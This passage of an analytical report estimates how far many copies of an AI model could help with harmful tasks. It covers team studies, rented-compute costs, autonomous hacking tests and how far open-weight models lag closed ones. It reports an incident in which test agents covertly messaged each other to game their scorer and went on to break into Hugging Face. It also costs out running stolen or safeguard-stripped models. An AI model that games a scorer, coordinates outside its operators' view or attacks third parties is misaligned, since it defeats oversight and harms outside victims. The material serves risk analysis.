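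Copies of a model can split the reading of a thousand documents almost perfectly, but they can hardly split the repair of a program in which each fault shows up only after the previous one is fixed. Many harmful tasks involve both kinds of work. An intruder can look for weak points in many places at once, but getting from the first foothold to the valuable data is mostly a series of steps that must be done in order, and extra copies help there mainly by trying alternatives at each step.

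Amdahl's law ignores the work of coordinating copies, which makes its estimate of the gain from adding them too high. The estimate can also be too low, because the law assumes the job stays the same size. An operator with ten times the copies may choose a job with ten times as many separate parts, such as more targets, which shrinks the share of the work that must be done in sequence.

### Copies compared with a human team

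An operator can start a thousand copies within minutes and stop them when the work is done. None needs training, because each starts with all of the model's knowledge. The copies can read one another's complete working notes, which human colleagues rarely keep. They are also expendable, so an operator can assign a hundred to experiments that will probably fail.

Coordination still takes a lot of computation, because copies don't share thoughts. They exchange text, which each copy uses tokens to read. If every copy sends one message to every other copy, ten copies exchange 90 messages and a thousand exchange 999,000. A coordinator reduces the traffic but becomes a bottleneck. Human firms have the same problem. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares groups of agents with firms, which benefit from size up to a point, after which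 further growth hurts them. It recommends looking at what one more agent adds and what that agent costs.

Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two copies, then averaging the estimates of n copies is only as good as averaging those of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand copies are worth about five independent estimators, and so are a million. Majority votes suffer in much the same way. Human experts share errors too, but they have had different teachers and different careers, whereas copies differ only in the random choice of tokens and in what each has read or been told.

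Shared weaknesses also limit how much copies can gain by checking each other's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a faked image of a 3D design. To catch the fake, a judge would have had to open the project and inspect its shapes, which an AI judge that can't reliably operate the design software won't do. This problem mostly disappears when a program, such as a test suite, can check the work.

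### Controlled tests of teams

The largest controlled comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first kind, the agents worked alone and a program simply joined their results. In the second, a coordinator handed out the work and checked it. In the third, the agents debated as equals. The fourth combined a coordinator with direct contact between agents. Tools and instructions stayed the same, and each team had the same total reasoning budget as the single agent.

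| Benchmark | Success rate of one agent | Relative change with a team, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |

The teams' best result was in financial analysis, where the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and a coordinator then combined their findings. In Minecraft, an agent making an object only had to look up the recipe, place the materials and craft the item. The teams split this between an agent that researched the recipe, one that checked an inventory every agent could already see, and one that did the crafting. The average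 change across all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%, but this depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks.

Kim and colleagues propose that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The results in the table roughly fit this rule, with office work as a partial exception. But Minecraft, the most sequential benchmark, also had a high single-agent score, so we can't tell from it whether the sequential work or the high score caused the teams to fail. When the researchers allowed for having only six benchmarks, the term for this rule in their statistical model was no longer significant, though they still call the pattern their most robust finding. The 45% figure is better treated as a hint than as a threshold.

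The paper also reports that teams of agents working without contact amplify errors 17.2 times. This figure is an estimate, from the agents' records, of the extra work caused by coordination failures, not of the increase in wrong answers. Those teams failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2.

The study's small token budgets are a more serious limitation for the rented-cloud argument. The average trial used 4,800 reasoning tokens, which a team had to divide among its members, while the AISI experiments described earlier allowed millions. The study is therefore good evidence that splitting a small budget often worsens results, but weak evidence about an actor who can give every copy a large budget. The models are also from 2025 or earlier.

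Team size went up to nine. A weaker Google model did best with seven agents, and a stronger one peaked with fewer. The number of reasoning turns grew much faster than the number of agents:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The curve gives about 69 turns for six agents, 157 for ten and 400,000 for a thousand. The last figure is unreliable as a forecast because the curve is based on only a handful of agents, but it suggests that a large group needs a different way of communicating from the ones in this study.

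Combining different models, which might add different ideas, does not always improve a team's results. In a preliminary test of 13 mixed teams on web research, Kim and colleagues found that those with a coordinator scored on average 12.6 points below teams made up only of the stronger model, while those that debated as equals scored 2 points above.

A theoretical reason to prefer one agent comes from Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent has in front of it, and M the messages that a team passes along. If the team derives M from C, the messages can't contain more information about the answer than C does:

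I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

A single agent that makes perfect use of the information in front of it can do at least as well as a team given the same information, because it could write the team's messages itself and then do whatever the team would have done. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered records, so a team that divides up and filters the material may do better. The proof also doesn't cover a team whose members gather different information, because their messages no longer derive from what the single agent has.

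Tran and Kiela tested four models on questions that require combining several facts, giving a single agent and five kinds of team the same reasoning budget. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the best kind of team 38.0%. With 100 tokens, teams scored 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%, but the researchers discount this result because 100 tokens left no room for useful reasoning. Here too the budgets were tiny, and the questions suited a single line of thought.

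In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that the tokens used per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams as coordination took up more of them. This measures efficiency, and a less efficient team of fifty might still finish something that eight agents could not.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of cooperation among copies was an accident. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began a hacking test with tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. It had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. Agents looking for ways to cheat found that they could leave each other messages through a shared software store, and by 13 July about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 agents helped break into Hugging Face, a company that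 hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for the safety organisation Redwood Research. Before their report, the attack appeared to be the work of one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

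No human organised the group. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments during its active periods, and other agents passed on parts of their assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents developed signals for reserving shared equipment or telling others to stop, but they also duplicated one another's work and sometimes stopped cooperating and came into conflict.

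Wijk and colleagues judged that the group of agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. Progress often depended on agents running experiments to help the others, even when this was likely to ruin their own task. Discoveries also spread quickly. After one agent found a weakness at Hugging Face and another confirmed it, hundreds stopped their own work to build on it.

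This is the best evidence so far that copies can achieve more together than one can, but nobody gave a single agent the same total budget and opportunities as a control. The comparison therefore rests on the judgment of the investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI and had access to more than a thousand full records.

The incident also contains a striking example of a shared error. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer codes for any of their tasks. They had concluded from a research paper about the test, however, that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. The scorer did no such check. Most of the group's work over the next day or so went into getting around it, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same effort, as the agents looked for clues about how the scorer worked. More than a thousand agents did not correct a mistake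 that one well-informed person could have cleared up in a sentence. (A crowd of humans with the same paper might have made it too.)

The case bears on only one part of the rented-cloud argument, whether many copies achieve more than one. OpenAI had started the agents, paid for them and supplied the machines, and some ran on a model it had not released. The agents did not have to obtain weights or rent anything to form the group. Their activity fell sharply once many of the runs ended, including those of all the central coordinators the investigators had identified.

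### Weaknesses that copying doesn't remove

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, marking the results by hand to the standard it expects of employees. The October 2026 round gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Every piece of work would have needed revision or been rejected if a person had submitted it.

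In November the test included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models, including the two that top Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

How much copying could raise the leaders' October score of 65% depends on whether the copies miss the same requirements. If five copies each met a random 65% of the requirements, independently of one another, the chance that at least one met any given requirement would be 1 − 0.35⁵, or 99.5%. An editor who could recognise the best version of each part could then assemble nearly perfect work. But if all the copies missed the same 35%, even five thousand of them would still score 65%. Epoch AI tested single models, not groups, so its scores don't show which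 case is closer to the truth.

The kinds of mistake models make suggest that copies share much of the weakness. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important results. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. A group of such copies would lack new ideas, and the copies reviewing the work would tend to approve the wrong draft.

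The test does make models look somewhat worse than they are. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, so the remaining tasks are partly those that models fail. And many harmful tasks don't require the polish of a published research article.

### Can a crowd replace a better mind?

People who expect large groups of AI copies to achieve a lot point to human institutions. Companies of mostly ordinary engineers routinely design and build airliners, which no individual could do. On this view, a large enough group of mediocre workers will surpass any individual, because it can divide the work, keep records and catch mistakes.

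A group of copies can finish a job that a single attempt would almost certainly fail, provided the group can check and keep partial progress. Suppose a job has ten steps and a copy gets each step right 10% of the time. The chance of getting through all ten in one go is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But if the group can check each step before moving on, it needs about ten tries per step, or about 100 in total. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked in roughly this way, since they could tell when a step had succeeded and pass the result on to the others.

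The opposing view is that some discoveries need a kind of mind that none of the copies has. The calculation assumes that somebody already knows the steps and can tell when one is right. Sometimes the discovery is that everyone has been asking the wrong question, and until someone sees this, there are no steps to divide among the copies. More copies don't help if none of them would ever have the idea, and if one does, the others must still recognise it.

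Human institutions are also weaker evidence than they seem that many copies of a model can achieve more than one, because their members differ in ability. An institution can give its hardest problem to its best scientist, who may be far better than the average. No copy of a model is better than the others, except by luck. An operator can give the copies different reading and roles so that they know different things, but they all reason with the same weights.

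Neither side has a decisive experiment. The disagreement matters less for this argument than for forecasts of scientific progress, because many harms don't require discovering anything new. Fraud and most intrusion use known methods, and the operator can often tell whether a step has worked, so groups of copies are likely to be most useful for these tasks. A claim that copies of a weak model could invent a new kind of weapon needs much stronger evidence, including some sign that a single copy occasionally has the necessary ideas.

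### Judging a particular model

An analyst can first list the steps of the task and mark those that depend on an earlier result. Under Amdahl's law, the share of total time those steps take limits how much adding copies can speed up the task. The analyst can then compare one copy with a group that uses the same total number of tokens, and repeat the comparison with larger totals.

The commonest mistake is to let the group use more tokens than the single copy and credit the difference to teamwork. Tran and Kiela think this explains many of the advantages that other researchers have reported. Suppose, with invented figures, that a test has 200 tasks and gives these results:

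| Arrangement | Total tokens per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 10 million | 60 |
| Ten copies with 1 million each | 10 million | 52 |
| One copy | 100 million | 78 |
| Ten copies with 10 million each | 100 million | 81 |

Ten copies solved 35% more tasks in the last row than one copy did in the first, but nearly all of that improvement came from spending more. At equal budgets, the group solved eight fewer tasks than the single copy in the smaller test and three more in the larger, a difference that could easily be chance on 200 tasks. The group may still finish sooner, which matters if the target could notice the attack and respond, so the analyst should record the time taken as well as the score.

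Reading the failed attempts can also show whether adding copies is likely to be useful. If the ten copies fail on different tasks, or in different ways on the same task, a larger group with a good way to check answers may well solve more. If they all give the same wrong answer, adding copies will increase the group's confidence but not its accuracy.

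## What it costs to run a model on rented machines

One of the largest open-weight models will run on a machine with eight data-centre chips. Such a machine rented for roughly $22 an hour in October 2026, so almost anyone can afford one for a day. The cost of a finished piece of work is much harder to estimate, because it can vary several hundredfold with how many agents share the machine and how often they succeed. An analyst has to work through memory, chips, speed, rent and success rate in turn, then date the estimate, because the price of a given level of ability falls quickly from year to year.

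### Memory and chips

The weights have to fit into the memory of the chips that run the model:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Many developers publish a model's weights, also called parameters, at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. An operator can round them to 8 or 4 bits to save memory, which usually lowers quality somewhat. A trillion parameters take 2,000 GB at 16 bits and 500 GB at 4 bits. An H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so the 4-bit version needs at least seven of them. Providers usually rent out machines with eight, which hold 640 GB. The 16-bit version needs at least 25 chips, which takes four such machines.

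The model also needs working memory to store intermediate results for every token it processes, so that it doesn't have to repeat the calculation. The amount depends on the model's design, but 100 kilobytes per token is a reasonable figure for illustration. A record of 130,000 tokens, the most that AISI's agents kept before summarising, would then take up 13 GB, so the 140 GB left over on the eight-chip machine would hold the records of about ten agents. If each record stayed below 35,000 tokens, forty would fit.

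All of these agents use the same set of weights, so the first copy of the model needs eight chips, while the next nine need only working memory. Multiplying eight chips by the number of copies will give an estimate that is far too high, unless each copy has a machine to itself.

### Why one user is slow and forty are cheap

To write a token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory and do arithmetic with them, and the fetching takes much longer. Jacob Cannell, quoted in Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, put the ratio of operations to bytes fetched at about 1,000 to 1 for chips of around 2022, which could do up to 10¹⁵ operations a second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes. At two operations and one byte per weight, a chip writing for one user would use about 0.2% of its arithmetic capacity.

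Operators work around this by *batching*, which means serving many users or agents at once. The chip fetches each weight once and uses it to compute the next token for all of them. Total output rises almost in proportion to the number served, until the chip runs out of arithmetic capacity or working memory.

The RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, shows how much the speed for one user can differ from the total speed for a large batch. Each second, it reads about 1,000 GB from memory and does 8.3 × 10¹³ operations. A model with 20 billion parameters at 4 bits takes up 10 GB, so the card can read the whole model 100 times a second and write at most 100 tokens a second for one user. Its computing speed would allow about 2,000 tokens a second across a large batch.

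Mistaking a batch speed for a single-user speed makes a task look faster and cheaper than it is. If an agent has to write a million tokens one after another, it needs almost three hours at 100 tokens a second. At a batch speed of 2,000 it would need eight minutes, but no single agent gets that speed. The mistake is easy to spot when an estimate gives one figure for tokens per second without the number of agents sharing it.

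Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. All the weights must still be in memory, so the total number determines how many chips the model needs, while speed depends more on the number used for each token. One model can therefore cost several times as much to run as another of the same size.

### From hourly rent to cost per token

The cost of writing a million tokens is

(chips × rent per chip-hour × 1,000,000) / (tokens per second × 3,600)

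Renting eight chips at $3 an hour each costs $24 an hour. If together they generate 2,000 tokens a second, enough for forty agents at 50 tokens a second each, they produce 7.2 million tokens an hour at $3.33 per million. A single agent running at 50 tokens a second on the same eight chips would generate only 180,000 tokens an hour, at $133 per million.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an hourly price of $2.74 for completed H100 rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised offers, based on 36 listings from 34 providers. The first figure gives more weight to high-volume rentals, so the second is probably closer to what a newcomer renting one machine would pay.

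Nvidia's newer B200 chip has about 180 GB of memory, so four can hold the trillion-parameter model at 4 bits. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article with interviews from TechCrunch, reports that the index provider Ornn put the B200 at $8.92 an hour in early December and its competitor SemiAnalysis put it at $6.62. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 for 28 November. The table uses each of these rents and assumes 2,000 tokens a second for every machine.

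| Machine | Price measure | Rent per chip-hour | Rent per machine-hour | Cost per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | Completed rentals, October | $2.74 | $21.92 | $3.04 |
| 8 H100s | Advertised median, October | $3.53 | $28.24 | $3.92 |
| 4 B200s | SemiAnalysis, December | $6.62 | $26.48 | $3.68 |
| 4 B200s | Ornn, December | $8.92 | $35.68 | $4.96 |
| 4 B200s | EconoTimes, November | $9.52 | $38.08 | $5.29 |

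The B200 is a faster chip, so assuming equal speeds makes it look worse than it is. At SemiAnalysis's price, four B200s would have to generate tokens 21% faster than eight H100s at $2.74 to be cheaper. At the highest price, they would have to be 74% faster. The choice of rental price changes the cost per token by less than a factor of two.

### The cost of a task

Agents read far more than they write, because each step starts from the record of all the previous ones. Token budgets usually count both the tokens read and the tokens written. Reading a token costs less than writing one, because a chip can process many tokens of existing text at once. Text the machine has already processed costs almost nothing to read again if the stored results are still in memory.

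AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the cost, at the developers' advertised prices, of 100-million-token runs on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. A run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. With open-weight models, it cost $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro and an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2.

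Pricing all 100 million tokens of the GLM-5.2 run at $3.04 per million gives $304, more than six times the advertised price. Treating reading separately gives a better estimate. Suppose, as round assumptions, that the model has a trillion parameters and that the agent writes 2 million tokens, reads 5 million for the first time and gets the other 93 million from stored results. Suppose also that the machine writes 2,000 tokens a second and reads 20,000. The run then takes 1,000 seconds of machine time for writing and 250 for reading, which costs $7.61 at $21.92 an hour.

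The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last column divides the cost by the 20 hours a human expert would need.

| Assumption | Cost of the run | Cost per equivalent human hour |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $7.61 | $0.38 |
| Advertised rent of $3.53 | $9.81 | $0.49 |
| Twice as many chips, at the same speed | $15.22 | $0.76 |
| Memory for ten agents instead of forty | $25.88 | $1.29 |
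| Machine busy a quarter of the time | $30.44 | $1.52 |
| No stored results, so the agent rereads everything | $35.92 | $1.80 |
| One attempt in five succeeds | $38.06 | $1.90 |
| One agent alone on the machine | $245 | $12.25 |

The number of agents sharing the machine affects the cost most, and the rent affects it least. If a single agent runs at the advertised rent, needs 16 chips, rereads everything and succeeds once in five attempts, each success would cost $3,522, or $176 per equivalent human hour, which is more than many experts charge. The same model can therefore be far cheaper or somewhat more expensive than a person, depending on how well the operator runs it.

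Much of the difference in practice comes from idle chips. A provider charges for every hour whether or not the machine is working, and a small operator may lack the steady stream of work that keeps a commercial service busy. Even AI startups may have committed themselves to servers they no longer need, according to brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*. An estimate that multiplies a machine's top speed by all the hours in a month probably ignores idle time.

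The human-hour column also assumes that the agent finishes the job. On average GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the attack and then stalled. Dividing its $46 by 20 hours would give $2.30 an hour for work it did not complete. The proper figure is the cost per success:

cost per success = cost per attempt / chance of success

AISI avoided this problem on its smaller hacking tasks by comparing costs only where both models succeeded every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a separate comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 71 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 for a run of fixed length but only 45 times cheaper per solved task, probably because it needed more tokens. This method selects easier tasks, so the ratios may not hold for harder ones.

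Longer jobs also cost more for each hour of human work they replace. In line with AISI's comparison of tokens and human time, if a one-hour job takes one million tokens and a 40-hour job takes one billion, the longer job uses 25 times as many tokens per hour of human work.

### The $168 network attack

The best recent figure for the cost of a harmful task comes from a closed model. On 1 December 2026, AISI published test results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The median successful run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had a median of $429 and 42.6 hours.

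AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network followed many recommended security practices. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that AISI did not plant a way into this network, although it had planted one in The Last Ones. The models worked without human help and built or repaired some of their own tools.

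The task was easier than a real attack in other ways besides the disabled safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A security team might have noticed the intruder during its 15 hours of work and shut it out. The $168 also excludes the cost of getting access to a model this strong without its safeguards, and getting that access is the main obstacle for most people.

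Even so, $168 is a low cost. It would pay a human security tester for 67 minutes, at an assumed fee of $150 an hour. If failures against a defended network raised the cost tenfold, it would still be only $1,680. Lack of money is unlikely to prevent an attack of this kind by someone who already has such a model.

The $168 is an estimate of the cost of model usage, not of what a thief with the weights would pay to rent machines. If the model fitted on one machine with eight H100s and ran at the same speed, renting that machine for 15.4 hours would cost $338. A thief who used the same machine to attack ten networks at once might pay $34 for each. If the model needed four such machines, both figures would be four times as high.

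### Prices that mislead

Token prices fell in 2026 while the cost of renting chips rose. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. He describes the industry's costs as increasingly "underwater" compared with its prices.

If the actor is an ordinary customer of a company that sells tokens, the analyst should use the company's list price, even if it is subsidised. But an actor who has stolen the weights, or altered an open model to remove its safeguards, usually has to run the model on rented machines and pay the full cost of the hardware. Using the price of a seller this actor could not buy from would make the estimate wrong.

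Eight H100s rented at $21.92 an hour would have to handle about 13,000 tokens a second, counting both input and output, to match GLM-5.2's advertised price of $46 for 100 million tokens. To match DeepSeek V4-Pro's $1.19, they would have to handle about 510,000 a second. These speeds are less implausible than they sound, because stored results mean that most of the tokens need very little processing. DeepSeek may also have cheaper hardware or better software than an outsider would. Even so, an outsider should not expect to run the model for $1.19. AISI did not use the developers' own services for the open models, and it warns that real computing costs may vary.

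Lowest-price listings are misleading in a different way. A September 2026 snapshot of GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* shows an H100 from $0.158 an hour. The median advertised price a month later was about 22 times as high. The site includes *spot* machines, which the provider can take back when it needs them. One machine may well be available at the lowest price, but an actor who wants to run a hundred for a week will have to pay closer to the median.

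Large orders can also run into a shortage of chips. Renting 8,000 H100s for a day would cost about $526,000 at $2.74 per chip per hour, if that many were available. If they weren't, the actor would have to offer more, sign a longer contract or wait. Separate copies of a model don't need to be in the same building, so the actor could also rent from several providers or use 800 chips for ten days. Both take more time and give others more opportunity to notice. An estimate that multiplies the price of one chip by several thousand, without addressing when the chips would be available, has probably ignored these limits.

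Reports conflict on how scarce chips were in late 2026. Сизов's article says B200 rents rose over three months by 40% on Ornn's index and 20% on SemiAnalysis's, while The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. New restrictions on serving Chinese customers may explain some of the disagreement. Ornn's head of markets told TechCrunch that the restrictions had caused a single small dip. The head of the cloud company General Compute estimated that they might return about a gigawatt of computing capacity to the market, but he did not expect a serious glut. An analyst should get a quotation for the required quantity and date, because an index can't show whether a particular order would go through.

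### How many copies

Much larger numbers appear in arguments about the first human-level AI. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, estimated in 2022 that whoever created such a system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The number comes from dividing the computation used in training by the computation one copy uses in a year:

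copies for one year = training compute / (compute per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

A training run of 10³⁰ FLOP would use as much computation as running about 320 million copies of a model for a year, if each copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. That run would be some 160,000 times larger than the one for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

The result depends heavily on this ratio. Byrnes points out in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that raising a person into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of the engineer's work. If AI training were as efficient as human learning, the hardware that trained the first human-level system could run only about 20 copies for a year. Byrnes had no good explanation for why the two estimates differ by seven orders of magnitude.

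The number of copies also depends on how much inference compute each copy uses. Ord starts from a similar estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expected the chips from a training run to support "millions" of copies. If a model reaches its ability by using 100 times more inference compute on each task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, so several hundred million would become several million. Or the developer could keep the same number of copies and let each work 100 times more slowly. Amodei thought AI systems worked at 10 to 100 times human speed, so the slowed copies might work at human speed or slower.

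Ord concludes that the first human-level systems might cost more to run than the human labour they replace, which might give governments and researchers time to study them before they changed the economy. The cost of each task would also make stolen or published weights less useful to someone who wants to run a model at large scale. Ord adds that this gives little protection against an actor who needs high performance on only a few tasks, such as finding information needed to acquire a biological weapon, because that actor can spend heavily on each one.

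The developer may not have the computing power to spare, either. If it rents its machines and has spent 99% of its budget on training, it can afford only about 1% as many copies until it raises more money, though a successful human-level system would presumably attract investors quickly.

A well-funded criminal organisation could afford to rent machines for a large, temporary group of agents, but not for the hundreds of millions of copies in Karnofsky's estimate. An eight-chip machine rents for $21.92 an hour, so if it runs ten agents, each costs $2.19 an hour. A million dollars would then pay for 52 agents running day and night for a year, or about 208 if forty fit on a machine. At ten per machine, the same money could pay for about 19,000 agents for a single day, if enough machines were available.

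### Could one graphics card be enough?

Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC could run a human-level AI with well-refined algorithms. If he is right, most of this costing is irrelevant. The PC he had in mind contains an RTX 4090, which rents from $0.06 an hour in GPUTable's September snapshot. He pointed out that even if he were wrong by a factor of ten, renting eight of Nvidia's larger A100 chips already cost less than $10 an hour in 2023.

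Byrnes based his estimate on the human brain, which has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each synapse carries a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second in total. Joe Carlsmith, in a report on the brain's computing power, allowed 1 to 100 operations per signal. Byrnes thought one was enough, because much of what a nerve cell does resembles a few simple logical operations. That puts the upper end of his estimate at 10¹⁴ operations a second, close to the card's 8.3 × 10¹³.

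He considered even this conservative, since a programmer who understood the brain's methods could implement them directly without imitating nerve cells. He guessed, without justifying the number, that this might save a factor of 100. He gave the example of a programmer who needed a 3-gigahertz PC to imitate every detail of a 1990 game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. Less exact imitations had run the same games on 25-megahertz machines.

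Memory was the harder part of the argument. Byrnes guessed that about a tenth of the brain's cortex stores the sort of knowledge found in a language model, and that this knowledge would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10 GB, which the card could read 100 times a second. In 2024 he partly withdrew this argument because people with exceptional memories, such as Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, made 10 GB look too low. He felt more comfortable with a limit of 100 GB. The card has only 24 GB of memory, so a model close to 100 GB would not fit on it. Byrnes nevertheless kept his original probabilities.

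Cannell objected that memory and computation trade off against each other, so compressing the brain's knowledge would greatly increase the arithmetic needed to use it. He estimated that training a human-level AI would take roughly 1,000 graphics chips because of the memory required. Byrnes replied that GPT-3 stores its knowledge compactly and, by his rough estimate, still does more thinking per operation than the brain. That estimate treats one pass through GPT-3 as equal to one human thought, which is hard to justify. Byrnes lowered his probabilities slightly after the exchange.

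Byrnes's greatest doubt was that researchers might miss an important principle the brain uses and make up for it with brute force. He also allowed that he might be wrong about memory, and that an AI might need the 10 to 100 terabytes he estimated from a count of synapses. That would take 125 to 1,250 H100s, costing about $340 to $3,400 an hour to rent.

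## How soon a dangerous capability reaches people outside the leading labs

In 2026, an ability that first appeared in the best closed models usually appeared about three to seven months later in models whose weights anyone could download. An analyst can use that lag to estimate when an outsider with a rented machine could have the ability. This could happen sooner if someone steals a closed model's weights or gets a hosted model to comply with a harmful request, or later if the outsider can't yet afford to run the downloadable model.

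### Three routes to a model

Customers can pay to use a hosted model on the day the company releases it, but the company's safeguards stay in force. The company can train the model to refuse harmful requests, screen traffic with separate programs called classifiers, ban users, fix failed safeguards, and withdraw the model. Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos models so that it can monitor and block dangerous requests, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

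A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all of these measures, because they depend on controlling the machine that runs the model. The model's training to refuse remains, but AISI warns that anyone with the weights can often reverse it easily. In AISI's hacking tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro refused tasks only occasionally, and a few repeat attempts got past the refusals.

Someone who steals a model gets the same file that the developer would have published, so the only safeguard that comes with it is its training to refuse harmful requests. The delay between a model's release and its theft depends on the security of a few companies, and no average figure is available. The delay can be negative, because companies sometimes hold back their strongest models, and a thief might take one before any customer has used it.

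An analyst can instead estimate the chance that a leading model's weights are stolen before an equally capable open model is published. Suppose each of four leading companies has a 5% chance per year of having its best model's weights stolen (an invented figure), and open models are five months behind. The chance of at least one theft within those five months is 1 − 0.95^(4 × 5/12), or about 8%. On these numbers, most people are more likely to get the capability through publication, though a state with good spies might have a much better chance of stealing it first.

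### Measuring the open-weight lag

The usual way to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones is to take the best open-weight model on a given day and find the first day a closed model scored as high. Raschka (2026) did this for 3 December 2026 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. The open leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337 on a general ability index, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

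Open models' lag was only 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published Kimi's weights. It then grew by a day every day because no better open model came out. Measuring the lag on the day of a release therefore understates how far behind open models usually are.

Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over many days. It found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. When it instead required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months.

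Both figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers focus more on the public ones. The index also leaves out models that closed labs have not released. This matters a great deal for theft, because a thief could take an unreleased model, but it doesn't affect how long someone would wait for today's public abilities to become downloadable.

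Forecasts that the gap will close deserve suspicion. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, published in June 2026, Dborin (2026) fitted a straight line to the shrinking lag on one popular index, and the line reached zero on 3 December. The title was partly a joke. When Dborin repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks, the average lag had stayed just under five months throughout. Raschka measured the lag on 3 December itself and found that it was three months on a related index.

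Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, measured by the length of task that models can complete. It reports that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but the same kind of extrapolation failed in December.

### The lag in hacking

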